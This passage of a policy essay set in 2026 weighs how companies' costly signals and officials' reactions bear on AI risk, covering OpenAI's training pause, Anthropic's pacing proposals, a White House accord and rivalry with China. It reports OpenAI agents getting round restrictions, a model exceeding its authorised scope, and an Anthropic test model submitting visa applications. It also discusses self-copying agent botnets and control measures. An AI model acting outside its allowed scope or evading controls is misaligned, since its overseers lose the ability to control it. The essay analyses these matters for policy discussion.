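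Musk and Sam Altman both agreed with him that weekend. Altman had just told Fortune that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, which he called an "ill-advised moment" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Later in September, OpenAI disclosed further incidents in which its agents had got round restrictions, and paused training and much other work with its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

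### What the warning cost its authors

Delaying the share listing was a smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than the headlines about Altman's decision suggested. The New York Times had already reported in June that the company might wait until 2027, according to Business Today's *2026 public debut* (2026). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", though she left open an earlier date if business went especially well. OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March, according to Financial Express's *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026), so it did not immediately need more money from investors. A company in this position would probably have waited even if its chief executive had no fears about AI, so the delay should barely change anyone's estimate of the danger.

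OpenAI gave up more by pausing training and shelving a flagship model, because it lost sales and let its rivals use the time. Sacks suggested that the companies had a selfish motive for slowing down, since they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if one of their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. He may well be right, but a company has reason to fear such a lawsuit only if it thinks its model could do the damage. The pause is much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because OpenAI would have had reason to hold back a model that ignored its limits even if AGI were 20 years away.

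How much Anthropic is giving up is harder to judge. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so by his own account the company would lose little from a successful slowdown. Letting evaluators into the company does carry a risk, because they see its trade secrets. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits the laboratories for letting evaluators in but thinks they have not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect those secrets. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic also hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.25% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in October.

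On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which set out principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace overall. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, in a post that Common Dreams reproduces in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a rival that kept working would increase that length by about 27% in six weeks, so the delay was a real but modest sacrifice.

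Amodei proposed that the law make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, but Anthropic set itself a wait of 14 days, as Michael Parekh (2026) points out in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Parekh also cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. The rise may have had other causes, but investors did not regard the new commitments as ruinous.

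#### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for slowing it. The American Conservative makes the familiar charge of regulatory capture and sees the proposal as the beginnings of a cartel. It also questions the evaluators' independence. It writes that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

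Whether a slowdown would help the leading companies depends on how it works. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that progress at the frontier comes mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI. A cap on every company's rate of improvement would keep those two in front, while a cap on only the most capable models could let others catch up. That may help explain why Musk and Demis Hassabis supported a slowdown, so their support is weak evidence of altruism.

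Sacks made two more specific accusations on X, which the Los Angeles Times quotes in *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*. The first was that the companies wanted to suspend antitrust law to form a cartel. This has some basis, because Amodei's second step does need government permission for rivals to coordinate. The second was that they wanted a regulatory approval process to replace product liability. Amodei's November essay contradicts this. In passages Zvi quotes, Amodei writes that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability and that states should be free to go further than federal law. He wrote this eleven weeks after Sacks's post and may have been answering his critics, but a company seeking protection from lawsuits would have asked for the opposite.

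OpenAI's pause and the shelved model are therefore good evidence that the company had trouble controlling its systems. Anthropic's delay is moderate evidence that Amodei believes what he says. The postponed listing is nearly worthless as evidence, although it was the easiest of these acts to explain to voters.

### From "hoax" to a signed accord

Trump had already told reporters that week that AI was "going to be fine" and that his only concern was failing to win. In a series of posts on 14 September, he called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX" and compared it to warnings about climate change. Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him, according to Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*.

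Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If the regulation really would bankrupt them, their request was an extremely costly signal, and Trump had given a good reason to believe them. But the economist George Stigler argued half a century ago that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit, as The New Indian Express recalls in *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. If that was true here, the companies expected to benefit from the rules. Sacks's talk of a cartel fits Stigler's argument but contradicts Trump's view that the same rules would destroy the companies.

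Sacks also told the companies to slow down on their own. Johnson said Congress would lose the race to China if it rushed into an emergency session, and added, "We don't need everybody to panic right now" (The Independent News, *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as 'hoax'*). The Defense Department posted an image promoting "Americanism, not effective altruism", which expressed hostility to safety advocates but contained no claim about AI.

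Congress was more divided. Senate Republican leader John Thune was working with Democrats on a bill about catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. In the House, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte proposed placing government auditors inside laboratories and giving the government a "kill switch" for dangerous agents. But the electoral calendar made quick legislation unlikely, whatever members believed, because the House was about to leave for its districts until after October.

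On 29 September, fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, Trump signed a one-page accord at the White House with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats;
- an internal team that checks those controls and fixes any problems;
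- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord is voluntary, and Trump described it as self-policing. But its text also includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), so Trump signed a document that allows for the kind of regulation he had just ridiculed. Still, an official who thought the danger was a hoax could have signed it comfortably, because it places no burden on the government and mostly involves companies doing what several had already begun.

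#### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

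The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force asked the president's science advisers for a study of AI risk, covering cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Michael will build a system for laboratories to report breaches and other incidents. The leaders had warned the companies that they would not tolerate late notification, and their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The meeting discussed no new laws or rules.

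The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. Its main purpose is to coordinate enforcement against foreign states, criminals and others who misuse American AI, as The National Law Review explains in *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It also advises on rules that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

Members of the Force and the accord's signatories agreed on deadlines when they met on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. According to CNA (2026), the companies will also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by that date, which is a weaker promise than the others.

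### What the officials actually doubted

An official who doesn't act on a forecast may doubt the date, doubt the consequences, worry more about something else, or believe the forecast privately while denying it in public. Officials' statements in 2026 fit some of these explanations much better than others.

| Who | What he said or did | Closest position | What fits poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | Called the danger a hoax and said that whoever wins AI wins | Doubts the dangerous consequences; fears losing to China more | Signed the accord two weeks later |
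| Sacks | Told companies to slow down themselves if their models scared them | Doubts that government should act, which is none of the four | Had disputed the speed of progress itself in 2025 |
| Johnson | Rejected a moratorium because China would overtake America | Fears losing to China more | Also wanted to make sure the models were safe |
| Bessent | Worried about an intelligence explosion, according to an industry source | Seems to accept the danger, but fears a Chinese lead more | Criticised alarmism in October |
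| Vance | Took alarm at Mythos in spring and backed Trump in September | Unclear | Could have feared hacking without ever fearing a takeover |

Very few of these remarks are about when advanced AI will arrive. Sacks's remarks quoted in the Los Angeles Times include nothing like the case he made in August 2025 against imminent AGI. When Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, he described a technology that "many say is bigger than the Industrial Revolution". He evidently did not think AI was weak, but he denied that it was dangerous.

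Vance is the most likely candidate for the fourth position, because a vice president has strong reasons not to contradict the president in public. But a simpler explanation fits his behaviour equally well: Mythos could already hack, while the September warnings were about something that had not happened yet.

### Rivalry with China

Trump cited China as his reason for postponing the May order, for rejecting a slowdown in September and for calling the opposition to data centres a conspiracy. Johnson made the same argument. Bessent said that if China led in AI, "nothing else would matter".

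Such a person can agree with Amodei about the danger and still oppose him. Let L be the loss from an AI catastrophe and W the loss if China wins the race. Suppose that an American slowdown would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 3 percentage points but raise the chance of a Chinese victory by 5. The slowdown is worthwhile only if

0.03 × L > 0.05 × W,

which means that L has to be at least about 1.7 times W. An official who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as a catastrophe should refuse to slow down. One who thinks it would be half as bad should agree, because 0.03 is more than 0.025. They can hold identical views about the date of AGI.

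The New Indian Express describes a more elaborate model of the race, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Its four parameters are the gap between the two sides, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Remarks like Trump's and Bessent's amount to assuming the largest possible winner's advantage, which shrinks the range of agreements either side could rationally accept.

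The size of America's lead matters too. If a slowdown raised the chance of a Chinese victory by only 1 percentage point instead of 5, it would be worthwhile even for someone who thought the two outcomes equally bad. Alberto thinks China is far enough behind for this to be plausible, and Amodei also believes America could slow down without losing its lead. Trump says America is well ahead and also that it has no time to spare. Both claims could be true only if China would catch up very quickly, and he didn't estimate how long that would take.

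If China slowed down as well, the 5 points would disappear. An official who believed in the danger but opposed a slowdown because of China should therefore be keen on a joint agreement that both sides could check, while one who thought the danger imaginary would see no point in it. The administration did explore guardrails with Beijing after Mythos. In September, eleven days after the "hoax" posts, it announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence. This fits concern about rivalry better than disbelief in the danger, although a hotline requires little commitment and Sacks thought China "very unlikely" to join any global agreement.

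China's response gave him some support. Its foreign ministry answered the American debate by condemning fearmongering and confrontation, and the state newspaper Global Times portrayed Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. But the Los Angeles Times reported that China's spy chief warned, on the same day as Trump's posts, that AI could endanger the Communist Party's control of the country. Verification is a separate obstacle, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. The New Indian Express compares the problem with the 1963 test-ban treaty, which covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere but not underground, because other countries could not reliably detect underground tests from a distance.

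Some of the administration's conduct fits the China argument badly. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China, which is hard to square with a belief that the winner of the race takes everything. Amodei's proposals include tighter chip controls, which would slow China directly, so an official who opposes a slowdown because of China should at least welcome that part. The administration also had domestic reasons to resist a slowdown. Trump called AI and data centres the greatest engine of economic development in history, and share prices slipped on the morning of 14 September because a slower build-out would mean fewer orders for chips and construction materials.

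Rivalry with China still explains what officials said in 2026 better than doubt about timelines does, but it explains their actions less well. In Trump's case, its influence is also hard to separate from a dislike of regulation that he would probably have had anyway.

### Why a demonstration worked in April

Mythos moved officials because it was easy to act on. They did not have to trust Anthropic's forecasts, since outside testers could examine the model. The possible victims, such as banks and government networks, were obvious, and agencies already existed to protect them. The September warning had none of these advantages apart from the Hugging Face attack, which was itself a demonstration. Amodei admitted that people could easily dismiss the attack because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. They could also blame it on one careless company.

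The administration's responses to Mythos and to the September warning differed more in tone than in results. It answered Mythos with voluntary testing of models and the warning, after two weeks of abuse, with voluntary audits. The accord even covers models that break into systems by themselves, a danger the companies had by then experienced. The administration did nothing about the speed of AI research, the newest part of Amodei's warning.

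Officials can safely wait for a demonstration if it comes early enough for them to respond before serious harm occurs. Hacking ability comes close to meeting this condition. A tester can measure it on a practice network without hurting anyone, and a company can hold the model back while others repair their software. Even so, officials had little time. By the time Trump signed the order in June, UK AISI had already found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview on the institute's longest hacking tasks. If OpenAI had been less willing to cooperate with governments, a voluntary order would have achieved little.

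The government would have less time to prepare for the botnet that Amodei fears. If the earliest date in his 6-to-12-month window were right, it would have about four weeks after the Force's 12 February deadline to turn the Force's conclusions into working rules. Nor could it learn much by waiting for a convincing example, because a swarm of agents that had copied itself onto thousands of hijacked computers would already be a disaster.

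Recursive self-improvement would give governments less time to respond as the danger grows. If AI research sped up until the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every month instead of every four months, that length would grow 16-fold during a 120-day review instead of twofold. A government that took two months to respond to Mythos could respond just as quickly the next time and end up much further behind.

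Officials can avoid this trap by looking for smaller, earlier demonstrations, such as agents that evade restrictions in a controlled test or a measured rise in the speed of a laboratory's research. These are less persuasive than a break-in at a bank. Some will be false alarms, and a company with shares to sell might stage one, so governments would need their own testers to confirm them. One such demonstration appeared on 5 November, when METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed. Four weeks later the administration and the companies agreed on dates for auditors, controls and board reviews, but they set no limit on how fast a laboratory may use AI to build its next model.
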